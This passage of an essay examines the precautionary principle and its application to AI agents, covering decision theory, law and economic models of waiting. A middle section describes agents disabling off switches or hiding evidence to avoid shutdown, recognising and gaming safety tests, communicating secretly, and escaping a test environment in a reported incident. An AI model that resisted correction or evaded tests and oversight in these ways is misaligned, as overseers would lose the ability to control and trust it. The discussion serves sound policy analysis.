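The second gamble has a smaller chance of the best outcome and a smaller chance of the worst. Both gambles have an expected value of zero, so someone who goes by expected value would consider them equally good. But suppose that only −10 counts as fatal and that a difference of ten percentage points in its probability is large enough for Peterson's version of the principle to apply. The principle then requires people to prefer the second gamble, so the two cannot be equally good. The full proof also needs dominance and total order.

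Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but rejects its assumptions. First, Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, and many people want precaution most when no such list exists. Second, the Archimedean condition assumes that benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. Believers in precaution deny this, so their principle predictably conflicts with the condition.

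The third reason is that Peterson's version compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem imagines a team that has to repair a leaking nuclear plant. To add some numbers, suppose that plan X could kill the team in eight mutually exclusive ways, each with a 5% chance, and plan Y in only one way, with a 20% chance. The total risk of death is then 40% under X and 20% under Y. Peterson's version still recommends X because 5% is lower than 20%, though any cautious person would choose Y.

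Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could answer each objection, but Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by all three in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Stewart (2024) extended both theorems in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* to cases where people cannot compare some of the likelihoods or values. His version of the first theorem needs only two assumptions, but one of them is close to the pesticide clause above, and he concedes that a defender might reject it. He is less sympathetic to the complaint about unknown outcomes, because he doubts that the principle has any interesting use unless people can say at least roughly what they fear.

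Peterson's theorems do not refute precaution, but its defenders must either accept or reject the Archimedean condition. If they accept it, a large enough benefit can outweigh a risk of catastrophe, and precaution becomes a risk-benefit comparison that gives catastrophes a very heavy weight. If they reject it, they may have to turn down any benefit, even saving millions of lives, to avoid a somewhat greater chance of catastrophe.

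### Far-fetched catastrophes

Anyone can imagine a catastrophe. If that were enough to trigger the principle, it would apply to every new technology, including the harmless ones.

The usual reply is to ignore risks below some minimum probability, as regulatory agencies often do. But the principle is mainly for cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, and a threshold is least useful in those cases. David Resnik asks instead whether the threat is *plausible*, though a plausible threat may still be extremely unlikely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looks for scientific arguments, for instance that the threat fits with what scientists already know or resembles earlier cases.

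The test would have worked well for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, but only from 1974, when chemists described how CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. That was long before anyone discovered the ozone hole, but companies had been selling CFCs since the 1930s, when nobody had thought of the danger. A plausibility test excludes far-fetched dangers, but it also misses the unforeseen ones that Boyer-Kassem's first objection relies on. It is hard to see how any usable rule could do better, because unknown dangers give no reason to restrict one new technology rather than another.

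### Gardiner's restricted maximin rule

Several philosophers have tried to turn precaution into a precise rule. An obvious candidate is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose option A yields a value of 7 or 6, and option B yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors A because its worst outcome is 6, compared with 5 for B. But if the first outcome is 99% likely for each option, B has an expected value of 14.9 and A only 6.99.

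Stephen Gardiner's solution, published in 2006, was to apply maximin only under four conditions, which he based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the likelihoods of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
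4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Gardiner's rule would reject a new food colouring that made sweets slightly brighter if there were credible reasons to think it might make children infertile. All four conditions would hold, at least if nobody could estimate the likelihood. The pipe coating saves 2,000 lives a year, which is a large gain, so it fails the second condition. The rule therefore does not apply, and the government needs some other way to decide. That seems right, but it means the rule cannot help with technologies that bring both large benefits and a risk of disaster. Gardiner thinks the rule does fit climate change, and that people who oppose precautions there are really disputing whether the conditions hold.

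Maximin is only one way to be careful. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and the authorities can add iron acetate, which harms animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether adding it would save the lake. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
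|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because its worst outcome, −12, is better than the worst outcome of adding iron, −17. Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares each outcome with the best outcome in the same column. Adding iron falls short of the best by at most 5, while doing nothing may fall short by 7, so this rule recommends adding iron. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary choice, but Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes account of the benefits people give up. The authorities might regret either choice, so "better safe than sorry" doesn't tell them which to make.

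### Steel's consistency test and Sunstein's own principle

Daniel Steel answers Sunstein's objection more directly. His 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* defends what Boyer-Kassem (2016), in *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?*, called a reasonable use of the principle. Steel wants precautions to be proportional to the threat, which he takes to require both consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. *Efficiency* means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

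One version of the precautionary principle that Steel discusses restricts an activity if a "scientifically plausible mechanism" could lead from it to a catastrophe. We can apply a similar rule to the pipe coating, with serious harm to health in place of catastrophe. The coating could cause such harm through a plausible mechanism, so the rule supports a precaution. A ban would be one such precaution, but it fails the consistency test because it would also cause serious harm through a well-known mechanism, contaminated water. The filter passes the test, and if several kinds of filter would work, the government should choose a cheaper one. If every precaution fails, Steel can require stronger evidence of harm before the rule applies, which may remove the conflict.

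Sunstein himself accepts precaution for the worst cases, under what he calls the *Anti-Catastrophe Principle*. When a catastrophe is possible but its probability cannot be estimated, he thinks regulators should leave a large margin of safety and require less evidence that the harm is likely. They should also choose the least costly way to reach that margin. Druzin and colleagues point out that critics of AI regulation therefore cannot simply cite Sunstein against all precaution about catastrophic AI.

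### What remains of the conflict with risk-benefit comparison

Whether the weak version conflicts with risk-benefit comparison depends on what "cost-effective" means. Kaivanto takes it to mean that a measure's benefits exceed its costs. This makes the weak version compatible with risk-benefit comparison, and he builds a formal model on this reading. Druzin and colleagues take it to mean only that a state should reach its goal as cheaply as possible. On their reading, a state could adopt a measure that costs more than it is worth, as long as no cheaper measure would achieve the same safety.

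The super-strong version conflicts with risk-benefit comparison because no benefit can justify lifting the ban. The strong version also conflicts with it if supporters treat precaution as a duty regardless of cost, as Kaivanto thinks the Wingspread group intended. He sees the same fault in ITIF's innovation principle, which he describes as a mirror image of the super-strong version.

The repaired versions can still conflict with cost-benefit analysis. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Orri Stefánsson counts Gardiner and Steel among those whose cautious choices can depart from the standard form of that analysis. Gardiner's rule would reject the food colouring even if a rough guess put the danger so low that the small benefit outweighed it. Steel's efficiency requirement ranks precautions by cost but does not require the benefits of any precaution to exceed its cost. Sunstein's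 principle comes closest to being compatible, since it applies only where probabilities are missing and leaves ordinary risks to cost-benefit analysis. But someone willing to use rough probabilities in those cases might still find that his large margin of safety costs more than it is worth.

### Does international law oblige states to regulate AI?

So far these principles have been proposals about what governments ought to do. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution already binds governments, and that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument has four main premises:

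1. AI may pose a threat of serious or irreversible harm.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
3. It covers technologies such as AI as well as the environment.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.

The first premise is the easiest to grant. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all, but the legal bar for precaution is low. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that precaution applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

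Whether precaution is a principle of customary international law is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted that no international court had yet recognised it as a general or customary principle. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend" towards making it customary law, and in 2024 it held that states must take a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The law seems to be moving towards recognition, although both of the tribunal's statements came in advisory opinions about the sea.

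The third premise is probably the weakest. EU courts have extended precaution to public health, but only under EU law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. The paper argues that environmental law was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. That is a good reason for states to extend the principle to AI, but it does not show that they have.

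Legal authorities are divided on the fourth premise. The Rio text rules out one reason for delay without imposing a duty to act, but the tribunal has linked precaution to the duty of states to take due care. The international lawyer James Crawford read the principle more weakly, as a justification for regulating before the evidence is clear. This reading could still help a state whose trading partners challenge its restrictions on AI products. The paper also favours placing the burden of proof on AI developers, though it acknowledges this idea lacks sufficient international support. In its 2010 judgment on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

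Druzin and colleagues' second argument relies on the human right to life. It may be more promising because human rights bodies already hear such complaints. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to deal with "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and in a case against Australia it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has found that states have similar duties over dangerous activities, such as operating a waste site or a reservoir near homes. But in those cases the court knew how people could die and roughly who was in danger. It would have to go considerably further to find a duty based on a disputed chance of extinction.

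Even if a court accepted the whole argument, states could still choose from a wide range of measures, because the argument leaves the form of regulation open and human rights law gives states some discretion over how to protect life. A government could probably comply by assessing the risks and licensing and supervising developers, without banning anything.

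## Why systems that act on their own may be different

Society puts up with car accidents largely because each one does limited harm and people can learn from it. A system that chooses its own steps may cause accidents that meet neither condition, even if careful engineers built it from ordinary software. Some of the reasons apply to any program that many people use, while others apply only to systems that are very good at planning, which driverless cars are not.

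### Identical copies

When many systems run the same software, one fault can make them all fail at once. Driverless cars, for example, may all misread a road sign on the same morning. But shared software also makes faults easier to correct than the mistakes of a million human drivers, because the company can repair every car with one update if it finds the fault and has time to react.

Copying also weakens the common safeguard of having one system check another. Suppose an agent's work passes through three checkers, each of which misses 10% of dangerous errors. Only 0.1% of those errors get past all three if the checkers miss errors independently, but nearly 10% do if the checkers are copies of one model with the same blind spot.

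Agents can also fail together by communicating. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term "normal accident" to the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents secretly exchanged messages.

It is less clear that restricting development would help. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that rules limiting who may build powerful AI would leave more applications dependent on the same few models. They compare this with the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could spread through huge numbers of them.

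### Records that stop predicting

A safety record describes a particular system doing particular tasks. Ladder designs change slowly, but a developer may replace the model behind an agent after a few months, and a user can connect the agent to a new tool in an afternoon.

Agents are also more likely to fail at longer tasks. If an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks without one, but fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes will do better, but the record on short tasks doesn't show how much better.

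Records can mislead even when a system takes no actions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer during testing.

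For similar reasons, the small amount of damage that agents have done so far is weak evidence that they are safe. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face swarm might have done far more harm to a more important and less secure target, and that developers have since trained much more capable systems. This is a reasonable worry, but a critic could use the same argument to dismiss any good record. The old record deserves less weight the more the system and its tasks have changed.

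### Goals that correction would frustrate

Unlike a car, a system that plans towards a goal may have a reason to interfere with people trying to repair it, because its plan is less likely to succeed if someone stops it halfway.

Suppose a company tells an agent to win as many customers as possible within a year. The agent has a 90% chance of reaching its target if it keeps running and a 10% chance if a manager switches it off. There is a 30% chance that the manager will do so. If the agent leaves the off switch alone, its overall chance of success is 66%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%, so an agent that ranks plans only by their chance of success will disable it, even if it has no fear of death or wish for power. The company could penalise the agent for touching the switch, but it would also have to anticipate other ways the agent could avoid a shutdown, such as hiding evidence that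 would lead the manager to order one.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) discuss reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. They argue that a capable enough agent could secure more reward by taking control of this process away from people, so it has an incentive to deceive and exclude them if it gets the opportunity. They extend the argument to all *long-term planning agents*, meaning systems that choose plans by how well they expect each plan to serve a goal over a long period.

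Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors, has since asked more broadly, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) quotes him saying significant losses of control are already happening.

Narayanan and Kapoor think dangerous goals would show up much earlier. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They expect organisations to give a system consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. This approach works well for a system that misbehaves as soon as it can, but it would not catch one that behaves well until it has more power.

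### Tests that a system can recognise

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Cohen and colleagues worry that a planning agent could behave similarly without being programmed to, because passing a safety test helps it reach its goal.

"Regulating advanced artificial agents" (Cohen et al., 2024) concludes that safety tests of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents are either dangerous or uninformative. For example, testers might want to know whether an agent would seize a company's servers. If they give it a real opportunity and it succeeds, they may be unable to take the servers back. If they don't, the agent may notice that the opportunity isn't real and behave well, so they learn little about what it would do outside the test.

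How much testers learn when an agent passes a safety test depends on how well a dangerous agent can recognise the test. Suppose safe agents always pass, and the testers initially put the probability that this agent is dangerous at 20%. A pass lowers that probability to about 1% if a dangerous agent would pass 5% of the time, but only to about 19% if it would pass 95% of the time.

Testers could avoid the dilemma by creating a fake opportunity that the agent believes is real. This gets harder as agents get better at spotting fakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that testers can examine a system's internals, and that advances in AI help to detect deception as well as produce it. They regard deception as an important engineering problem, but no more than that.

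Cohen and colleagues argue that developers should not be permitted to build "sufficiently capable" agents. Their argument covers only these agents, and they don't claim that tests of today's systems are useless. It is hard to know when an agent has become sufficiently capable, since one that can hide its intentions might also hide its abilities. This helps explain why Cohen and colleagues also want stringent controls on the resources needed to build such agents, which regulators can check before an agent exists.

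In *Position*, Osogami (2025) agrees that agents may pose existential risks but wants regulation to depend on the sequences of actions an agent carries out on its own. He thinks the computing power used in training is a poor measure of the danger, because agents gain much of their ability from computation while running. His measure seems closer to what makes agents dangerous, but regulators can observe a long sequence of actions only after someone has built the agent.

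### Harm that outruns the response

In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Circuit breakers work because a stock exchange's operator can stop trading, but no single operator could stop an agent that had spread across thousands of computers with different owners.

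The harm also depends on how long people take to notice it. An agent that corrupts ten medical records a minute will corrupt 100 if someone stops it after ten minutes, but 43,200 if it runs for three days. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face was not extremely fast, and attributes it to people's failure to control the agents. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, so the agents did not need to be fast to finish before anyone responded.

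The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants responded to an urgent loss of control at an AI laboratory. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) concludes that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. Such exercises can show whether an organisation is ready for a real emergency, though not how likely one is.

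Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026) proposes that accountable people have control of an AI agent only if they can prevent, interrupt or contain its unauthorised actions within the time available. It gives an example in which suspending one agent is not enough. A military officer suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments, and the screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated some of the work, keeps redirecting them.

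### Nobody clearly to blame

Suppose a hotel's AI booking agent sends guests' card details to a stranger. One company trained the model, another built the agent, the hotel gave it access to the payments system, and an employee told it to "sort out the refunds". Each could plausibly blame another.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* argues that before governments design liability rules for agents, they need ways to trace what agents do. It describes a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give each agent an ID before it goes into use. An ID would help trace the hotel's agent, but criminals could run agents without one.

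Other writers think the answer is often obvious but obscured by the language. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful way of making agents sound human. A Korean columnist in OhmyNews complains that developers say "the AI did it by itself" after successes and accidents alike, leaving themselves out of the sentence. If a car accelerated unexpectedly, its maker would look for a defect rather than claim that the car had discovered a new way to drive.

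Responsibility for an agent's actions is easier to assign when a company runs its own agents than when many parties share control or the person running the agent is anonymous.

### Less autonomy, or none

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as users give an agent more control. They think developers should avoid building fully autonomous systems, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. In their view, semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. How much better depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and what the people involved do.

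The general claim has exceptions. An automatic emergency brake takes control from the driver but makes driving safer, because it reacts faster than a person. But its designers knew what it would do. The claim is stronger for systems that write their own code, since nobody can list in advance everything they might do.

Keeping a person involved also has drawbacks. An employee who has to approve 500 actions a day may stop reading them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a system needs human approval for every action, the person usually ends up approving actions without checking them, or the system loses out to a competitor that skips the approvals. They prefer to monitor systems and call in a person when something looks wrong.

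In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) invoke the precautionary principle to argue for AI that is not an agent. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. To keep it from developing goals, they would train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on its interactions with the real world, or restrict it to questions about hypothetical situations. They want people to use it for scientific research, checking the actions that agents propose, and helping to build even smarter AI more safely.

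Like the water filter in the pipe-coating example, the Scientist AI is meant to remove most of the danger while keeping most of the benefit. If it works, the usual objection that precaution sacrifices too much becomes much weaker. But in 2025 it was a proposal, so nobody knew how much of the benefit it would keep. A company could also ask it which action would best serve some goal and have another program take that action. Together the two programs would form an agent, even if the Scientist AI had no goals.

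### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that autonomy calls for drastic restrictions on development. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect its effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did. They call catastrophe from a system with the wrong goals a *speculative* risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through further research. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements ruled out an impact.

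They don't think that this kind of uncertainty justifies strict limits in the meantime. Estimates of the danger vary by orders of magnitude, and nobody can measure the downsides of restrictions either. So they look for policies that help whether or not the catastrophe is possible. They would give each system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible and have it default to a safe state when it malfunctions.

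They argue mainly against *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training is getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by strengthening the computer systems of hospitals and power grids. They admit that some resilience policies, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course, although a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

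They do accept restrictions on how people use AI. In their account of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They credit regulators with a small but helpful role, mainly through the threat of revoking licences.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan set out when a restriction needs an especially strong justification:

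- It rests on anticipated harms and not demonstrated ones.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government.

The second condition mostly protects companies whose products other people misuse. It does little to protect a company whose own agents break into someone else's computers. By this standard, then, a rule about how developers contain their agents is less extraordinary than a ban on releasing a model.

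After the Hugging Face attack, the two revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a system. In their earlier argument, an organisation would gradually learn to trust a system before deploying it, but this offers no protection during those tests. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

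They still favour *control*, meaning safeguards outside the model, over spending more on *alignment*, which changes the model itself to make it behave as intended. They believe that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' bad behaviour was discovered while the agents were still poor at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

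That is encouraging, but it covers only the agents that people caught. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment. The second disagreement matters more here because, if control fails even occasionally, the outcome depends on what the agent was trying to do.

### Restricting permissions instead of capability

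The OhmyNews columnist separates four things that people often combine when they say that AI has become too powerful:

1. The language model's own abilities.
2. The autonomy of the agent built on it.
3. The agent's connections to real systems.
4. Its permission to access those systems and act on them.

People grant the last three, so the columnist argues that if those worry developers, they should take them back before calling for slower development of the models. The same image-recognition technology can find a tumour in a scan or a target for a weapon, and people choose whether a person or a machine makes the final decision to fire. The columnist would still consider slowing the models' development if someone showed that their abilities were already too dangerous.

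Restricting an agent's individual permissions is attractive because the restrictions are easy to apply and reverse. A company can let an agent draft payments but not send them, then allow it to send them if the drafts are good. But permissions that may each look harmless can be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read private emails and post on a website can leak the emails.

Permissions only work if the agent can't get around them, which depends on its abilities. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found their own way from a closed test environment to the internet. A weaker model might have stayed inside. Permissions therefore can't fully replace limits on capability. Open-weight models add a further problem, because whoever downloads one decides what it may do.

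### A driverless car and a general agent

The positions differ much less about a driverless car than about a general agent, for instance one that runs a company's computer systems.

| Position | Driverless car | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Outside the proposed ban, since it plans a journey and not a long-term strategy | No permission to build it if it is a sufficiently capable long-term planner |
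| Mitchell and colleagues | Acceptable if it stays within predefined constraints and people can intervene | Keep it semi-autonomous, without freedom to run its own code beyond set limits |
| Bengio and colleagues | Not the main concern, which is superintelligent agents | Build non-agentic AI instead, and use it to check agents |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Road-safety rules, with the threat of losing the licence | Liability, monitoring and minimal access, but no general limit on who may build it |
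| OhmyNews | Limit where it may drive and which outside systems can command it | Remove autonomy, connections and permissions before slowing the models |

None of these positions supports banning driverless cars, so Bloom's comparison with human drivers remains fairly sound. But a good record for driverless taxis is not evidence that general agents are safe. The taxi's software can fail across a whole fleet, but the car cannot adopt a different goal or copy itself onto other computers. If a taxi company let a general agent write and install the software for its fleet, it would need the precautions for both driverless cars and general agents.

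## Models of when to wait for more information

Whether to hold back a technology until more is known depends on what people would lose by waiting and how much they would learn. Economists have modelled this choice since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when society should allow the development of wild land. A developer can still build next year on land left wild this year, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it is built on. As Kaivanto summarises the argument, if people expect to learn what the wilderness is worth, they have an extra reason to keep it for now, because they can decide later with better information. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

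The *value of waiting* is what people gain by delaying an irreversible step until they know more. It can be large even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose that a technology is safe with a probability of 95%, in which case it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it causes an irreversible loss of *L* once someone builds it. If future benefits count as much as present ones, the expected value of building it now is

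0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × *L* = 19 − 0.05*L*.

If waiting one period reveals whether the technology is safe, society builds it only if it is safe and benefits from it for one period. The expected value of waiting is then 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is more than that of building now when *L* is above 190.

If the delay reveals nothing, society faces the same 5% risk in the second period with only half as much to gain, so there is no point in waiting. Society should build now if *L* is below 380 and never build if *L* is above 380.

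| Loss *L* | Value of building now | Best choice if delay reveals the truth | Best choice if delay reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | Build now | Build now |
| 300 | 4 | Wait | Build now |
| 500 | −6 | Wait | Never build |

When the loss is between 190 and 380, two people who agree about the danger and the benefits can still disagree about whether to wait, because one doubts that waiting would provide any new information.

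In practice, a delay usually resolves only part of the uncertainty. Suppose that research during the delay would detect a dangerous technology with probability *q* and would never raise a false alarm. Waiting, and then building only if the research finds no danger, is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × (1 − *q*) × *L*. This exceeds the value of building now if *q* × *L* is above 190. If the loss is 300, waiting is better only when the research has more than about a 63% chance of detecting the danger. So anyone who proposes a pause should be able to explain what research will happen during it and how likely that research is to find a problem.

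The example also assumes that nobody else builds the technology in the meantime. If a rival would build it anyway, waiting gives up some of the benefit without avoiding the loss.

In 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found that more scientific uncertainty often justifies more caution when today's actions can irreversibly increase future risk. In their model of a harmful substance that builds up as people consume, this result needs a further condition. It holds, for example, if people's *absolute prudence* is at least twice their *absolute risk aversion*. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save.

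The condition matters because the prospect of learning gives people a reason to keep their options open, but also a reason to worry less now, since they can expect to cope better once they know more. Economists often describe the value of consuming an amount *c* as *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ). Absolute risk aversion is then γ/*c* and absolute prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if γ is 1 or less, but many economists assume higher values.

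### The odds of harm and the cost of each mistake

Kaivanto derives a rule for restricting a technology from *signal detection theory*, which studies how to tell a real signal from noise. Let *p* be the probability of harm given the evidence so far. Let *R* be the cost of a mistaken restriction and *M* the cost of a mistaken permission, each compared with making the right decision. Restricting the technology has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*, and permitting it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Restriction is therefore better when

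*p* / (1 − *p*) > *R* / *M*.

The left side is the odds of harm. A regulator should restrict a technology when these odds exceed the cost of a mistaken restriction divided by the cost of a mistaken permission. This rule is the break-even formula *B* / (*B* + *L*) in another form.

Using odds makes it easy to add new evidence. The odds of harm after a test are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the result is from a dangerous technology than from a safe one. In the worked example where a mistaken restriction causes a loss of 20 and a mistaken permission a loss of 300, the threshold for restricting is odds of 1 to 15, or a probability of about 6%. The initial odds are 1 to 19, which is low enough to permit the technology. A test result that is twice as likely from a dangerous technology as from a safe one raises the odds to 2 to 19, so the regulator should then restrict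 it.

Few scientists would publish a result that weak. By convention, many report an effect only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 5% of the time, however bad a mistake would be. Kaivanto regards the precautionary principle as a way to compensate for the mismatch between this convention and what policymakers need. He thinks the principle would be unnecessary if scientists reported probabilities and policymakers weighed them against how bad each mistake would be.

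A comparison of restricting a technology with permitting it should count the side effects of the restriction. When governments phased out CFCs, some replacements proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. If better science is on its way, the harm from mistakenly permitting a technology should also include the lost value of waiting for that science.

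Kaivanto admits that opposing interest groups will contest all these numbers. The rule also requires both costs to be finite, so it covers only weak precaution.

### When to wait and monitor

Sometimes no available test could change the decision. If wrongly permitting a technology would be harmful enough, even a reassuring result would leave the odds of harm above the threshold for restriction, so the regulator should restrict it at once. The regulator should instead permit it at once if wrongly restricting it would be harmful enough. Kaivanto compares these cases to red and green traffic lights. In the amber zone between them, the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

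The size of this middle zone depends on *discriminability*, or how well scientific tests distinguish dangerous technologies from safe ones. Kaivanto measures it as the gap between the average test scores of dangerous and safe technologies, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. Let *K* be the expected loss from a mistaken restriction divided by the expected loss from a mistaken permission, before any test. In the worked example, *K* is (0.95 × 20) / (0.05 × *L*), or 380 / *L*. Suppose the scores follow bell curves and the regulator treats a decision as settled if a test has less than a 1% chance of changing it, whether or not the technology is dangerous.

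| Discriminability | Restrict now | Wait and monitor | Permit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tests reveal nothing) | *K* below 1 | Never | *K* above 1 |
| 0.2 (weak tests) | *K* below 0.62 | *K* from 0.62 to 1.62 | *K* above 1.62 |
| 2 (good tests) | *K* below about 1/770 | *K* from about 1/770 to 770 | *K* above about 770 |

If the possible loss is 3,000, *K* is about 0.13. In that case, a regulator should wait for the test result if its tests are good and restrict the technology at once if they are weak. Poor science is therefore a reason to decide quickly, but not always to restrict, because the decision depends on which mistake has the lower expected loss.

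The same model suggests one reason debates about technology become polarised. For people who don't trust scientists, discriminability is effectively zero, so the middle zone disappears. Those among them who worry most about lost benefits want to remove every restriction, and those who worry most about harm want to stop the technology.

The model covers only one decision. It shows when further evidence could matter, but not how long to wait or how widely people may use the technology in the meantime.

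### Regulatory sandboxes

One answer is a *regulatory sandbox*, a legal arrangement that lets a company test a new product on a small scale and for a limited time, under supervision and sometimes with relaxed rules. Developers also use the word "sandbox" for the sealed computer environments in which they test agents. Britain's financial regulator made the regulatory term popular when it opened a sandbox in 2016. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries. Britain's medicines regulator opened one in 2024 for AI software that is itself a medical device. The EU's AI Act, as adopted that year, requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox.

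In Kaivanto's model, a sandbox limits how many people a dangerous product can harm. This makes a mistaken permission less harmful and keeps the decision in the middle zone. Meanwhile, the regulator learns more about how bad each kind of mistake would be and gets better at telling safe products from dangerous ones. A trial of the pipe coating in a few towns would work this way.

Sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models much less well. A regulator can estimate what could go wrong with a program that reads X-rays, but nobody can list everything that careless or malicious users might do with a model that writes text, makes phone calls and operates other software. In a September 2025 revision of his paper, Kaivanto concludes that such models are ill-suited to sandboxes because regulators cannot credibly identify the losses from each mistake. A small trial also limits harm only if the harm stays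 within the trial, which is much harder to ensure for an agent with internet access than for the X-ray program.

### Learning without use

How much people learn from a delay depends partly on whether they can learn about a technology without using it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that they can. In their model, a new technology can spread through every sector of the economy, and its productivity grows faster than the old technology's, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none will come.

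In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. They assume that damage would be one to five times the output of each sector, and that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

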